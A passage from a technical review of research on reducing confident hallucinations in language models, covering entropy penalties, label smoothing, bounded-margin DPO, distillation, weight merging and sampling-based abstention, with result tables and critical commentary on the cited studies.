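Li and colleagues report somewhat encouraging results, although they used varied examples instead of an entropy penalty. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B repeated about 12% of its hallucinations identically in all ten samples. Fine-tuning on several wordings of each right answer raised the entropy over meanings mainly on questions the model got wrong. On TriviaQA, it raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.78 to 0.81, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 0.78. However, ordinary fine-tuning did better in two of nine comparisons across models and datasets.

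In image classifiers, label smoothing has made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, although a network that learned the smoothed targets perfectly would keep its answers in the same order. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) reported this in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, after testing networks on a mixture of photographs and sketches. Among the most confident tenth of predictions (9,088), ordinary training left 168 errors and smoothing with $\gamma = 0.1$ left 470.

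Xia and colleagues explain this by comparing the gradients of the two losses. Smoothing lowers the top logit more when the prediction is likely to be right, so it reduces confidence most where confidence is justified. This explanation is less secure than the result because it depends on how the loss is scaled. In the form that Meister and colleagues use, the added term lowers the top logit by the same amount for right and wrong answers if the model is equally confident in both.

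Varying the penalty's strength with the difficulty of each example may help. *Learning Sample Difficulty from Pre-trained Models for Reliable Prediction* (2023) weights the entropy term by each training image's estimated difficulty, which made it easier to reject errors than a constant weight did. Difficulty estimates add information that a uniform penalty lacks, but for a language model they would have to identify questions it answers confidently but wrongly, as well as those it is unsure about.

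## Experiments with entropy penalties in post-training

Researchers have tested the argument for penalizing low entropy in supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning. Only two of the studies below measure false statements, one in answers to factual questions and the other in summaries of news articles. The rest measure how well confidence matches accuracy on multiple-choice exams or mathematics problems.

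### Confident errors before and after post-training

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang et al., September 2026) compared five open base models with their post-trained versions. Each model answered 22,267 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA with greedy decoding. The table gives the number and share of wrong answers among those with an average token probability of at least 0.95.

| | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Wrong share of confident answers, base | Wrong share, post-trained |
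|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

Part of the tenfold to 35-fold rise occurred because the post-trained models are confident more often in general. Llama 3.1 8B's confident right answers, for example, also rose from 1,406 to 4,996. The last two columns allow for this. Among answers above 0.95, errors were three to ten times as common after post-training. ECE also rose in every pair, from 0.02–0.10 to 0.26–0.40.

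Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed 493, so few of them come from faulty grading. One post-trained Mistral model named Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars*, with an average token probability of 0.992. Confident errors were most common on fairly obscure subjects, with 10 to 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month.

The paper reports both 97 and 63 confident errors for the base Mistral-7B, and both 1,768 and 924 for the post-trained Qwen3-8B. Its two sets of results also conflict on whether the post-trained models are more or less accurate than their base versions. Confident errors rise at least tenfold in both sets, so the increase is well supported, but its exact size and the effect on accuracy are uncertain.

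### The chat template and the training stages

The base and post-trained models in this comparison differ in their prompts as well as their weights. The prompt for the base models had an instruction and two worked examples before each question, while the post-trained models received the question in their chat template, the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's. To separate the effect of the prompt from that of the weights, Huang and colleagues also gave the post-trained models a plain prompt with only "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it.

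| Confident errors | Base | Post-trained, chat template | Post-trained, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

With the plain prompt, the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, so the weights contribute to the rise. But dropping the template removed 49% of the rise in Mistral, 85% in Llama and 66% in Qwen, so the results don't support Huang and colleagues' claim that the weights cause most of it. The plain prompt lacks the instruction and examples that the base models were given, so comparing the post-trained models with the base models doesn't completely isolate the effect of the weights.

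Tulu 3, a post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, has public weights from each stage of training, which makes it possible to see which stage the confident errors come from. The model's answers stay about three tokens long throughout, so changes in length can't explain the trend.

| Stage | Confident errors | Wrong share of confident answers | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4.1% | 3.63 |
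| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8.0% | 2.82 |
| Preference optimization | 621 | 11.6% | 2.15 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 852 | 13.5% | 1.94 |

In the first series of models, every training stage adds confident errors and lowers entropy. In a second series, built on Mistral-7B, the number of confident errors falls from 186 to 13 after supervised fine-tuning, then rises to 655 after preference optimization. It falls because the fine-tuned model answers in sentences of about eleven tokens, and ordinary words with many alternatives lower the average probability. When Huang and colleagues lowered the confidence threshold to 0.80, the fine-tuned model had more confident errors than the base model (1,473 versus 1,341).

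### Bounding the preference margin

Huang and colleagues propose a remedy for the preference stage. The usual method there is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to a prompt $x$, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. It compares the model $\pi$ with a frozen copy of its starting point, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

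Here $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. A larger margin $\Delta$ always lowers the loss, so training keeps widening it even when nothing the model has learned favors one response over the other. The pressure to widen it weakens as the margin grows, because it is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which falls from 0.50 at $\beta\Delta = 0$ to 0.02 at $\beta\Delta = 3.8$.

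Huang and colleagues use this to derive a theorem that the entropy of the first token must shrink towards zero. This step is weaker because the margin compares two whole responses, and a model can widen it by making the rejected response less probable without making the preferred one more probable.

Their method, bounded dynamic margin DPO (BDM-DPO), stops the widening at a limit $M$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\big(\min(\beta\Delta,\, M)\big), \qquad M = 3.8\, e^{-H_{\text{ref}}/\ln |V|}$$

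$H_{\text{ref}}$ is the entropy of the frozen copy's first token and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Once $\beta\Delta$ passes $M$, the pair no longer affects training. The loss uses entropy to limit how far confidence can grow, but it isn't an entropy penalty in the strict sense because nothing in it rewards higher entropy.

If we treat the three answers to each example question as the whole vocabulary, $M$ is 3.20 for KNOWN, 1.42 for UNSURE and 3.30 for CONFIDENTLY WRONG. The limit can therefore help keep a question like UNSURE from becoming a confident error, but it is loosest for CONFIDENTLY WRONG, where the model is already sure of a false answer.

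With a vocabulary of realistic size, the limit hardly varies with entropy. Mistral-7B has 32,768 tokens and an average first-token entropy of about 0.91, which gives $M = 3.48$, compared with 3.8 for a question on which the model is certain. In a trial on 2,000 questions, standard DPO left 153 confident errors, a fixed limit left 142, and nine entropy-dependent versions left 138 to 143. Most of the reduction seems to come from having a limit rather than from making it depend on entropy.

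The main test started from the post-trained Mistral-7B, which already made 1,615 confident errors, and passed up to ten times over 3,000 preference pairs.

| Passes | Standard DPO: right | Confident errors | BDM-DPO: right | Confident errors | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 1,630 | 47.6% | 1,591 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 1,890 | 47.5% | 1,612 | 14.7% |
| 5 | 45.8% | 2,045 | 47.5% | 1,610 | 21.3% |
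| 8 | 43.8% | 2,409 | 47.6% | 1,559 | 35.3% |
| 10 | 42.9% | 2,137 | 47.6% | 1,480 | 30.7% |

The 35.3% reduction in the paper's abstract was measured after eight passes, and most of it reflects standard DPO getting worse. By then, BDM-DPO made only 56 fewer confident errors than the starting model, and after ten passes it made 135 fewer. Huang and colleagues call the ten passes a stress test. After one pass the two methods barely differ in this model, although the reduction was 5.3% in a Mistral model that had received only supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% (from 102 errors to 91) in a similar Llama model. On Qwen3-8B the limit made no real difference.

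Raising $\beta$ in standard DPO is simpler than using BDM-DPO and can work as well over one pass. When Huang and colleagues doubled $\beta$ from 0.10 to 0.20, standard DPO made 1,595 confident errors and BDM-DPO made 1,593. The advantage of BDM-DPO is that its results were nearly the same at every $\beta$ they tried, while standard DPO made 1,701 confident errors at 0.05.

BDM-DPO also preserved other abilities. After ten passes, MMLU accuracy was 62.7%, the same as before, while standard DPO lowered it to 61.8%. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, BDM-DPO scored 51.6% and standard DPO 49.5%. But the limit didn't stop overconfidence in general. Between the first pass and the tenth, the BDM-DPO model's ECE rose from 0.28 to 0.36 with no change in accuracy.

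Huang and colleagues also tested whether confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones among answers with confidence above 0.95. The AUROC of average token probability was 0.61 before preference training, 0.56 after standard DPO and 0.71 after BDM-DPO. This is direct evidence on the hardest step in the argument for higher entropy, because it suggests that limiting the margin left the model less confident in its false answers than in its true ones. A threshold or a selector could use that difference.

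### Label smoothing in instruction tuning

Confident errors already increase during supervised fine-tuning, where label smoothing is the best-tested remedy. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) compares open models fine-tuned on three instruction datasets, with and without a smoothing rate of 0.1. The results below are for MMLU after training on the Tulu 3 dataset.

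| | Right, no smoothing | Right, smoothing | ECE, no smoothing | ECE, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.0% | 60.3% | 0.096 | 0.028 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.1% | 64.6% | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.3% | 53.1% | 0.341 | 0.020 |

Smoothing also lowered ECE with the other two instruction sets and on two other multiple-choice tests, and accuracy never changed by more than about one percentage point. The experiments did not directly measure false statements, because the models only had to choose among listed options. The results also don't show whether smoothing harms the ranking of answers, as Xia and colleagues found it does in image classifiers.

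The benefit shrank in small models. Smoothing clearly improved the calibration of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, but did less for the 3-billion version and very little for the 1-billion version. Huang, Lu and Zeng explain this by a limit on how confident a small model can become. A model computes its logits from a list of $D$ internal numbers, and $D$ is smaller in smaller models. If each of these numbers and the final layer's weights stay within fixed bounds, the length of the whole vector of logits can't exceed $\rho\sqrt{D}$, where $\rho$ combines the two bounds. The highest probability the model can give to any token is then approximately

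$$\frac{1}{1 + (|V|-1)\,e^{-\rho\sqrt{D}}}$$

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and an invented value of $\rho = 0.25$, the top probability can reach 0.99 when $D = 4096$ but can't exceed 0.39 when $D = 2048$. A larger vocabulary lowers the maximum further. Smoothing only discourages overconfidence, so there is nothing for it to correct in a model that can't become overconfident.

The explanation depends on $\rho$ being similar in small and large models, and Gemma 2 2B doesn't fit it easily. It has a small $D$ of 2304 and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, yet it was badly overconfident and gained the most from smoothing. Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute this to Gemma 2's cap on the logits, which they say allows small models to become overconfident, but a cap would seem to have the opposite effect.

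Smoothing can also require more memory, because its loss involves the logit of every token in the vocabulary, whereas efficient versions of the ordinary loss avoid storing all the logits. For a text of 8,192 tokens, a standard implementation with smoothing needed 28 gigabytes. Huang, Lu and Zeng wrote a faster program that needs 1.2 gigabytes.

To reduce hallucinations, smoothing has to work on questions unlike those in the training data. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that it does. The researchers tuned three models on instruction data that left out many languages, then tested them on two translated exams, one in 42 languages and the other in 29. In Yoruba, which the tuning data didn't contain, ordinary tuning raised confidence without raising accuracy, and smoothing prevented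 much of the rise.

Averaged over the 42 languages, ordinary tuning on the OpenHermes instructions raised Gemma 2 2B's ECE from 0.05 to 0.32, while ECE after tuning with smoothing was 0.04. Accuracy was 37% either way. Smoothing gave a lower ECE than ordinary tuning in all twelve comparisons, though the difference was sometimes small. For Llama 3.1 8B on the harder exam in 29 languages, ECE was 0.153 with smoothing and 0.159 without it. Ordinary tuning didn't always harm calibration. Mistral-7B's ECE on that exam fell from 0.150 before ordinary tuning to about 0.13 after it.

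### Soft targets from a larger model

Label smoothing spreads some probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. With a rate of 0.1 and 128,000 tokens, each token gets less than a millionth from smoothing, whether or not it fits the text. In knowledge distillation, the target probabilities come from a larger model, called the teacher. After "The student did well in", the teacher can divide its probability among "physics", "maths" and "assignments" and give almost none to unsuitable words.

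Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, used distillation to reduce hallucinations, and unlike the studies of label smoothing, they measured hallucination directly. They fine-tuned three small models on general instructions with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}$$

where the second term is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The models then summarized news articles from two collections, CNN/Daily Mail and XSUM. One score, factual consistency, comes from a separate model that judges whether the article supports the summary. Another, the factual rate, comes from a classifier that looks at how much attention the model paid to the article while writing. The table gives both scores on XSUM, in percent, for the largest $\alpha$ tested with each model.

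| | Consistency, ordinary tuning | Consistency, distillation | Factual rate, ordinary tuning | Factual rate, distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 73.8 | 76.2 | 91.2 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.2 | 80.9 | 59.1 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.0 | 77.6 | 71.6 | 73.6 |

On one collection, factual consistency improved by about two points in every model. On the other, CNN/Daily Mail, it improved by 1.4 points for Llama 2 and by 0.3 or less for the other two models. But the factual rate fell for Llama 2 on both collections, and for Llama 3.1 it fell from 80.7 to 78.0 on CNN/Daily Mail. Many of these differences are no larger than the variation between training runs with other settings. On four tests of general ability, distillation mostly matched ordinary tuning, although the setting that gave Llama 3.1 its best consistency lowered its score by about a point on two of them.

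Even the gains don't show that softer targets reduce hallucination, because the teacher's probabilities convey both uncertainty and information that the student lacks. The teacher has 13 to 70 billion parameters, more than the student. A control using label smoothing with the same entropy would have helped to separate the two effects. The study also doesn't record how confident the models were in their unsupported statements, so it provides no evidence on confident errors.

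### Why rewarding correctness concentrates probability

Reinforcement learning can concentrate probability even when many responses are correct. Ma and colleagues give a short argument for why. If a correct response earns 1 and any other response earns 0, the average reward for a question is the total probability of the correct responses:

$$J = \sum_{y \text{ correct}} \pi(y)$$

Expected reward is a linear function of the response probabilities, so giving all the probability to a single highest-reward response always maximizes it. When several responses tie for the highest reward, any distribution over them achieves the same maximum. Maximizing the reward therefore allows collapse onto one correct response but doesn't require it.

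Sampling helps to explain why collapse happens anyway. Jin and colleagues work out how one training step changes the logit $z_v$ of a token $v$. Leaving aside the clipping that limits large updates, the change is roughly in proportion to

$$(1-\pi_v)\,A \;\text{ if the model sampled } v, \qquad -\pi_v\,A \;\text{ if it sampled another token}$$

where $A$ is the advantage of the response. When $A$ is positive, the sampled token gains and all the others lose. Probable tokens turn up most often in the samples, so successful responses mainly strengthen tokens that were already probable. Negative advantages tend to do the reverse. Jin and colleagues checked this by training on only one kind of token at a time. Average entropy ended at 0.015 when they left out the negative advantages and at 0.88 when they left out the positive ones.

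Ma and colleagues give another reason why collapse leads to confident errors on new questions. A model's logits change gradually as the wording of a question changes, but the right answer can change abruptly, so a model that has become certain of its answer to one problem may stay certain when a single number in the problem changes, even if it is now wrong. In their experiment on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, ordinary GRPO raised the overconfident part of calibration error from 0.31 to 0.36.

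### Four entropy coefficients

To test whether an entropy bonus counteracts this, Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, on about 17,000 problems using GRPO with entropy coefficients of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002. The negative coefficient rewards low entropy and so speeds up the collapse. They then compared the average log probability per token of right and wrong responses.

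Before training, the model generally gave right responses higher probabilities than wrong ones. Ordinary GRPO raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them. A negative entropy coefficient (−0.001) made the model more overconfident and narrowed the gap further, while positive coefficients (0.001 and 0.002) reduced both effects. Overconfidence was lowest at 0.002.

The order matches the amount of entropy exactly, and only the coefficient changed, so this is good evidence that the bonus itself affects confidence. The wider gap in confidence between right and wrong responses matters more, since uniform flattening wouldn't be expected to make confidence more informative. But the experiment covers one model and one subject, and Jin and colleagues show the gap only by comparing distributions, without reporting AUROC or a count of confident errors. They also average confidence over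 every token of a long solution, most of which is working rather than the final answer.

Some of the extra entropy may come from varied wording. During training, entropy closely tracked the variety of word sequences in the responses, with a rank correlation of 0.88. This measure of variety counts two phrasings of the same solution as different, so it can't show whether the answers themselves varied.

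### Entropy explosion and ways to control it

At a coefficient of 0.002, entropy didn't settle. It kept rising in the later part of training, a failure that researchers call entropy explosion. The formula for the best distribution under an entropy bonus helps to explain why a slightly larger coefficient can have such an effect. Suppose one token earns a reward of 1 and each of 150,000 others earns 0, a vocabulary about the size of Qwen's. The best probability for the right token is

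$$\frac{e^{1/\alpha}}{e^{1/\alpha} + 150{,}000}$$

The right token's probability is 0.91 at $\alpha = 0.07$ but only 0.13 at $\alpha = 0.10$. In the earlier example with three answers, $\alpha = 0.35$ gave sensible probabilities, but here it would leave the right token with a probability of about 0.0001. These numbers don't carry over to GRPO, which rewards whole responses and needs much smaller coefficients, but a large vocabulary makes the change from too little entropy to too much similarly abrupt. GRPO may also make the problem worse late in training, because once every response in a group is right, all the advantages are zero and only the entropy bonus still acts on the model.

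The extra entropy harms long responses most. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being unsuitable, only 37% of 1,000-token responses will contain no unsuitable tokens.

The adaptive bonus is meant to prevent both collapse and explosion. It has a floor $\delta$ for the average entropy $H_k$ at step $k$, and a coefficient $c_k$ that changes by a fixed amount $b$ after each step:

$$\alpha_k = \begin{cases} c_k & \text{if } H_k < \delta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad c_{k+1} = \begin{cases} c_k + b & \text{if } H_k < \delta \\ c_k - b & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

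When Jin and colleagues set the floor at the model's entropy before training, entropy first fell sharply, then recovered and fluctuated around the floor.

Other methods act on selected tokens. Clip-Cov limits updates on tokens whose probability and advantage are both unusually high, since these contribute most to the collapse in entropy. Jin and colleagues' method gives tokens with positive advantages a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. It lowers $\lambda$ by 0.05 when entropy is below a target and raises it by the same amount otherwise. Neither method rewards entropy directly, so neither pushes the model to choose tokens merely because they are improbable.

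The table gives average accuracy over 64 sampled responses per problem, on five mathematics tests and on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming.

| | Entropy | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, three versions | 0.02 to 0.12 | 44.1% to 45.0% | 7.9% to 12.4% |
| Adaptive bonus, floor 0.20 | 0.20 | 43.1% | 7.2% |
| Adaptive bonus, floor 0.37 | 0.31 | 45.4% | 6.3% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.21 | 45.0% | 7.9% |
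| Reweighted advantages, target 0.20 | 0.19 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

In mathematics, the models kept far more entropy with little or no loss of accuracy. In programming, which was not part of the training, accuracy was lower when entropy was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.89. Jin and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1. A lower temperature would select improbable tokens less often and might recover some of the lost accuracy.

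These results concern accuracy. The comparison of confidence in right and wrong responses covers only the four fixed coefficients, so it doesn't show whether the adaptive or token-specific methods also make wrong responses less confident. In short factual answers, the first token often matters most. Huang and colleagues point out that once the model has begun a name, the rest tends to follow almost automatically. A three-token name can therefore reach an average probability of 0.95 even if its first token has only 0.86. A penalty on that token alone could lower confidence in the answer without affecting the rest of the text.

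### Merging weights from before and after alignment

Developers can also recover calibration with no penalty at all. Weight merging takes a model's weights before alignment, $\theta_0$, and after it, $\theta_1$, and mixes them:

$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_0 + \lambda\,\theta_1$$

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that such mixtures recover calibration lost during alignment. A developer can try many values of $\lambda$ after training and choose one using questions with known answers, whereas changing a smoothing rate or an entropy coefficient requires training the model again.

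Merging requires access to the earlier weights, and it weakens every change alignment made, including the useful ones. Better calibration also doesn't guarantee that the merged model is less sure of its false answers than of its true ones. Huang and colleagues counted confident errors at each stage of training. Doing the same at several values of $\lambda$ would show whether merging removes these errors or only lowers confidence in general.

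## Diverse decoding: sampling many answers and comparing them

Diverse decoding changes how a program draws answers from a model's probabilities, whereas entropy penalties and weight merging change the probabilities themselves. People often confuse two practices that go by this name. A program can show the user one answer picked partly at random, or it can draw several answers in the background and compare them before it answers or abstains.

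### Temperature, top-p and diverse beam search

Temperature sampling draws each token at random from probabilities that the temperature has flattened or sharpened. Every token in the vocabulary keeps some probability, so a long text will eventually include an unsuitable one.

Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, cuts off this tail before each draw:

1. Sort the tokens from most to least probable.
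2. Keep the fewest top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.
3. Rescale those probabilities so that they add up to 1, and draw one token.

At $p = 0.9$, top-p keeps all three answers for UNSURE, only the right one for KNOWN and only the false one for CONFIDENTLY WRONG. It therefore removes the 2% chance that plain sampling had of giving the true answer to CONFIDENTLY WRONG. At $p = 0.7$, it keeps two answers for UNSURE, with probabilities of 0.53 and 0.47. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, describe two related rules, top-k and min-p. Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens, and min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's.

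Diverse beam search replaces the random draw with a search. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial texts, extends each of them by one token, and retains the most probable results. The finished texts often differ by only a word or two. Diverse beam search therefore divides the partial texts into groups that take turns at each position. The first group chooses as usual, and later groups score each token as

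$$\ln p(\text{token}) - \lambda \times (\text{times earlier groups chose it at this position})$$

Suppose there are two groups with one text each. On CONFIDENTLY WRONG, the first group gives the false answer, and the second switches to the true one once $\lambda$ exceeds ln(0.97/0.02), or 3.88. On KNOWN, the second group switches to a false answer once $\lambda$ exceeds 3.47. Any penalty strong enough to produce the true answer on CONFIDENTLY WRONG therefore also produces a false answer alongside the right one on KNOWN.

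### One random answer or several compared answers

The three example questions show why the two uses need separate evidence. All figures are for $T = 1$.

| | KNOWN | UNSURE | CONFIDENTLY WRONG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer is wrong | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| One random sample is wrong | 4% | 60% | 98% |
| Five samples all agree | 82% | 2% | 86% |
| At least four of five agree | 99% | 16% | 99% |

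Showing the user one random sample makes results much worse on UNSURE and barely improves them on CONFIDENTLY WRONG. Comparing five samples is much more useful. A program that answers only when all five agree withholds nearly every answer to UNSURE, but it also withholds the right answer to KNOWN 18% of the time. Requiring only four of the five to agree prevents most of those lost right answers. Under both rules, the program gives the false answer to CONFIDENTLY WRONG slightly more often than it gives the right answer to KNOWN.

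### Temperature and factual accuracy

*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) sampled ten answers per question at rising temperatures. Accuracy fell in every model and on every dataset, and two small Llama models lost over 60% of their accuracy in some cases. But the test used only questions that each model had already answered correctly, so randomness could not improve accuracy.

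Studies that keep all the questions find much smaller effects. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared $T = 0$ with $T = 1$ on 1,094 questions in four recent open models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 4 31B. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point, a difference well within what chance would produce.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested four temperatures in 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Accuracy was highest at $T = 0$ (greedy decoding) in 60% of them. Chance would give about 25%, so greedy decoding has some advantage, but a model's accuracy rarely differed by more than 3 points between its best and worst temperatures. The gap between the best and worst models was more than 70 points on documents of 32,000 tokens. The study also reports that a temperature of zero can raise the hallucination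 rate in most of the models.

The small effect makes sense if the model's probabilities are roughly right. Greedy decoding does well on UNSURE only because the top answer happens to be true. Over many such questions, a calibrated model would gain only 5.5 percentage points from always giving its top answer. On questions like KNOWN and CONFIDENTLY WRONG, temperature has little effect unless it is high. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) doesn't count temperature as a remedy for hallucination, since lowering it makes answers more repeatable but can't correct false associations in the weights.

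Randomness does more damage in long calculations, where one bad token can spoil everything after it. Troshin and colleagues measure this as sampling risk. Let $R(x)$ be 1 if greedy decoding from the partial text $x$ reaches the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\text{risk}(x) = R(x) - \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[R(x \text{ followed by a sampled token } v)\big]$$

In one school mathematics problem, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right total of 115 when it wrote 20 as the price of a pair of cleats, but got 105 when it wrote 30. Troshin and colleagues trained a small classifier to use the model's internal state to recognize positions where the choice of token can change the answer in this way. Their program decodes greedily at those positions and samples elsewhere. At high temperatures, this gave more right answers for the same variety of wording, but it made little difference at temperatures of 0.5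 and below. The classifier was trained only on problems that greedy decoding had solved, so its training data included no cases where the greedy token was the mistake.

### REAL sampling

Entropy can be high because the model lacks a fact, such as who wrote a film, or because a sentence could begin in many equally good ways. A low top-p cut-off helps in the first case but makes the text monotonous in the second. *REAL Sampling* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) varies the cut-off from token to token to suit the cause.

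They start from the observation that larger models in the same family have lower entropy on average. They train a tiny model, with 70 million parameters, to predict how entropy at each position falls with model size, and extend the curve to an imaginary model of infinite size. The entropy that remains there, $H_\infty$, stands for the real variety of good continuations. Anything above it counts as ignorance and lowers the cut-off:

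$$p = e^{-(H - H_\infty)/s}$$

where $H$ is the current model's entropy and a larger $s$ allows more variety.

UNSURE has an entropy of 1.08. If an ideal model would be certain of the answer, $H_\infty$ is 0, and with $s = 1$ the cut-off is 0.34, which leaves only the top answer. If the three options are equally good ways to begin a sentence, $H_\infty$ is close to 1.08, the cut-off is close to 1, and all three stay. CONFIDENTLY WRONG has so little entropy that the cut-off can't fall below 0.86, and only the false answer is left. Chang and colleagues prove that an accurate estimate of $H_\infty$ excludes every false token at $s = 1$, but they assume that the model's top tokens are true.

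Chang and colleagues tested REAL sampling on Pythia 6.9B, an open base model from 2023, by having it continue 16,000 prompts. They checked the results against Wikipedia by counting sentences that the relevant pages support and names that the pages don't contain. REAL sampling improved both factuality and variety. Combined with contrastive decoding, it produced text that was more factual than greedy decoding and more varied than top-p sampling at $p = 0.5$. Human judges also preferred it. This is the best evidence that showing users varied text need not reduce accuracy. However, it comes from open-ended writing, where much of the variety is harmless, and they measured variety by counting distinct word sequences, not distinct meanings.

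### Majority voting and answer instability

The simplest way to use several samples is to return the most common answer. For answers one token long, this approaches greedy decoding as the number of samples grows. On UNSURE, a vote among five samples is right 44% of the time, up from 40% for one sample, and a hundred samples would raise that to about 70%. On CONFIDENTLY WRONG, the five-sample vote raises the chance of the false answer from 97% to over 99.9%.

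Voting can beat greedy decoding when several lines of reasoning lead to the same answer. Suppose a model has three ways to work through a problem, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and only the first is wrong. Greedy decoding follows the first, but the other two both lead to the right answer, which wins the vote with a combined probability of 0.60.

A vote always produces an answer. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) use the entropy of the sampled answers, which they call answer instability, to decide whether to release it. For each of 130 prompts, they drew five samples at $T = 0.7$ from each of four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. The prompts were mathematics problems, exam questions and instructions with a checkable format.

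| | Majority answer right | Majority answer wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five samples agreed | 381 | 40 | 9.5% |
| At least one differed | 38 | 61 | 61.6% |

Releasing only the unanimous answers covers 81% of the questions and lowers the error rate among released answers from 19.4% to 9.5%. Utility rises from 0.61 to 0.66 at $L = 1$ and from 0.22 to 0.50 at $L = 3$. Abstaining on the split answers raises utility whenever the penalty for an error exceeds about 0.6 points, because only 38% of those answers were right. But 40 of the 101 errors were unanimous, so no agreement threshold can catch them.

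AUROC ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By task, it was 0.96 for the format instructions but only 0.68 for mathematics and 0.66 for exam questions, which are the task closest to factual recall.

### Semantic entropy and steered samples

For free text, a program can use semantic entropy instead. The method dates from 2023, a year before the paper by Farquhar and colleagues, and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If $n_k$ of $N$ samples fall into group $k$,

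$$\text{SE} = -\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N} \ln \frac{n_k}{N}$$

Ten samples grouped by meaning into sets of six, three and one have a semantic entropy of 0.90. In an example from *Semantic Energy* (2025), five wrong answers have the same meaning, so their semantic entropy is zero and they look reliable. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) points out that the 2024 paper on semantic entropy distinguished confidently wrong outputs from the errors it aimed to detect, so semantic entropy was never a complete test for hallucinations.

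Many hallucinations are less consistent across samples. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* found that in 16% to 47% of hallucinated outputs from nine post-trained Qwen and Llama models, the model had given the correct answer a probability of at least 0.2 at the deciding step. If that probability is exactly 0.2, five samples have a 67% chance of including the correct answer.

Independent samples often repeat one another, which wastes computation. Park and Cho (2025), in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, push each new sample away from meanings that have already appeared. While the model writes, a second model estimates how far the unfinished text $y$ and each earlier answer $s$ imply each other, on a scale from 0 to 1. The program then adjusts the score of each candidate token:

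$$\ln q(\text{token}) = \ln p(\text{token}) - \lambda \max_s E(y, s) + \text{constant}$$

Here $E$ is the estimate for the text with the token added. Suppose the first sample for CONFIDENTLY WRONG is the false answer. With $\lambda = 4$, the probability of drawing it again falls from 0.97 to 0.37, and the probability of drawing the true answer rises from 0.02 to 0.42.

These probabilities no longer reflect the model's confidence, so Park and Cho weight each sample by $p/q$ before computing the entropy. If the second sample is the true answer, its weight is 0.05 against 1 for the false one, and the semantic entropy is 0.19, compared with the model's actual entropy of 0.15 on this question. Steering finds the alternative sooner, but the weighting restores its low probability, so the model looks as confident as before. In tests on four question sets, steered samples covered more meanings than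 the same number of independent samples, and the uncertainty estimates were at least as good. Steering therefore saves computation on questions like UNSURE, but it doesn't help detect the errors on questions like CONFIDENTLY WRONG.

### Confident errors that survive resampling

*The Alignment Paradox* contains the strongest evidence against relying on samples from one model. It reports resampling 1,000 confident errors ten times each, at several temperatures. For Mistral-7B at $T = 0.7$, the recurrence rate was 68.4%.

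| Temperature | Mistral-7B: error recurs | Right answer appears | Qwen3-8B: error recurs | Right answer appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 1.2% | 96.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 3.8% | 86.8% | 2.6% |
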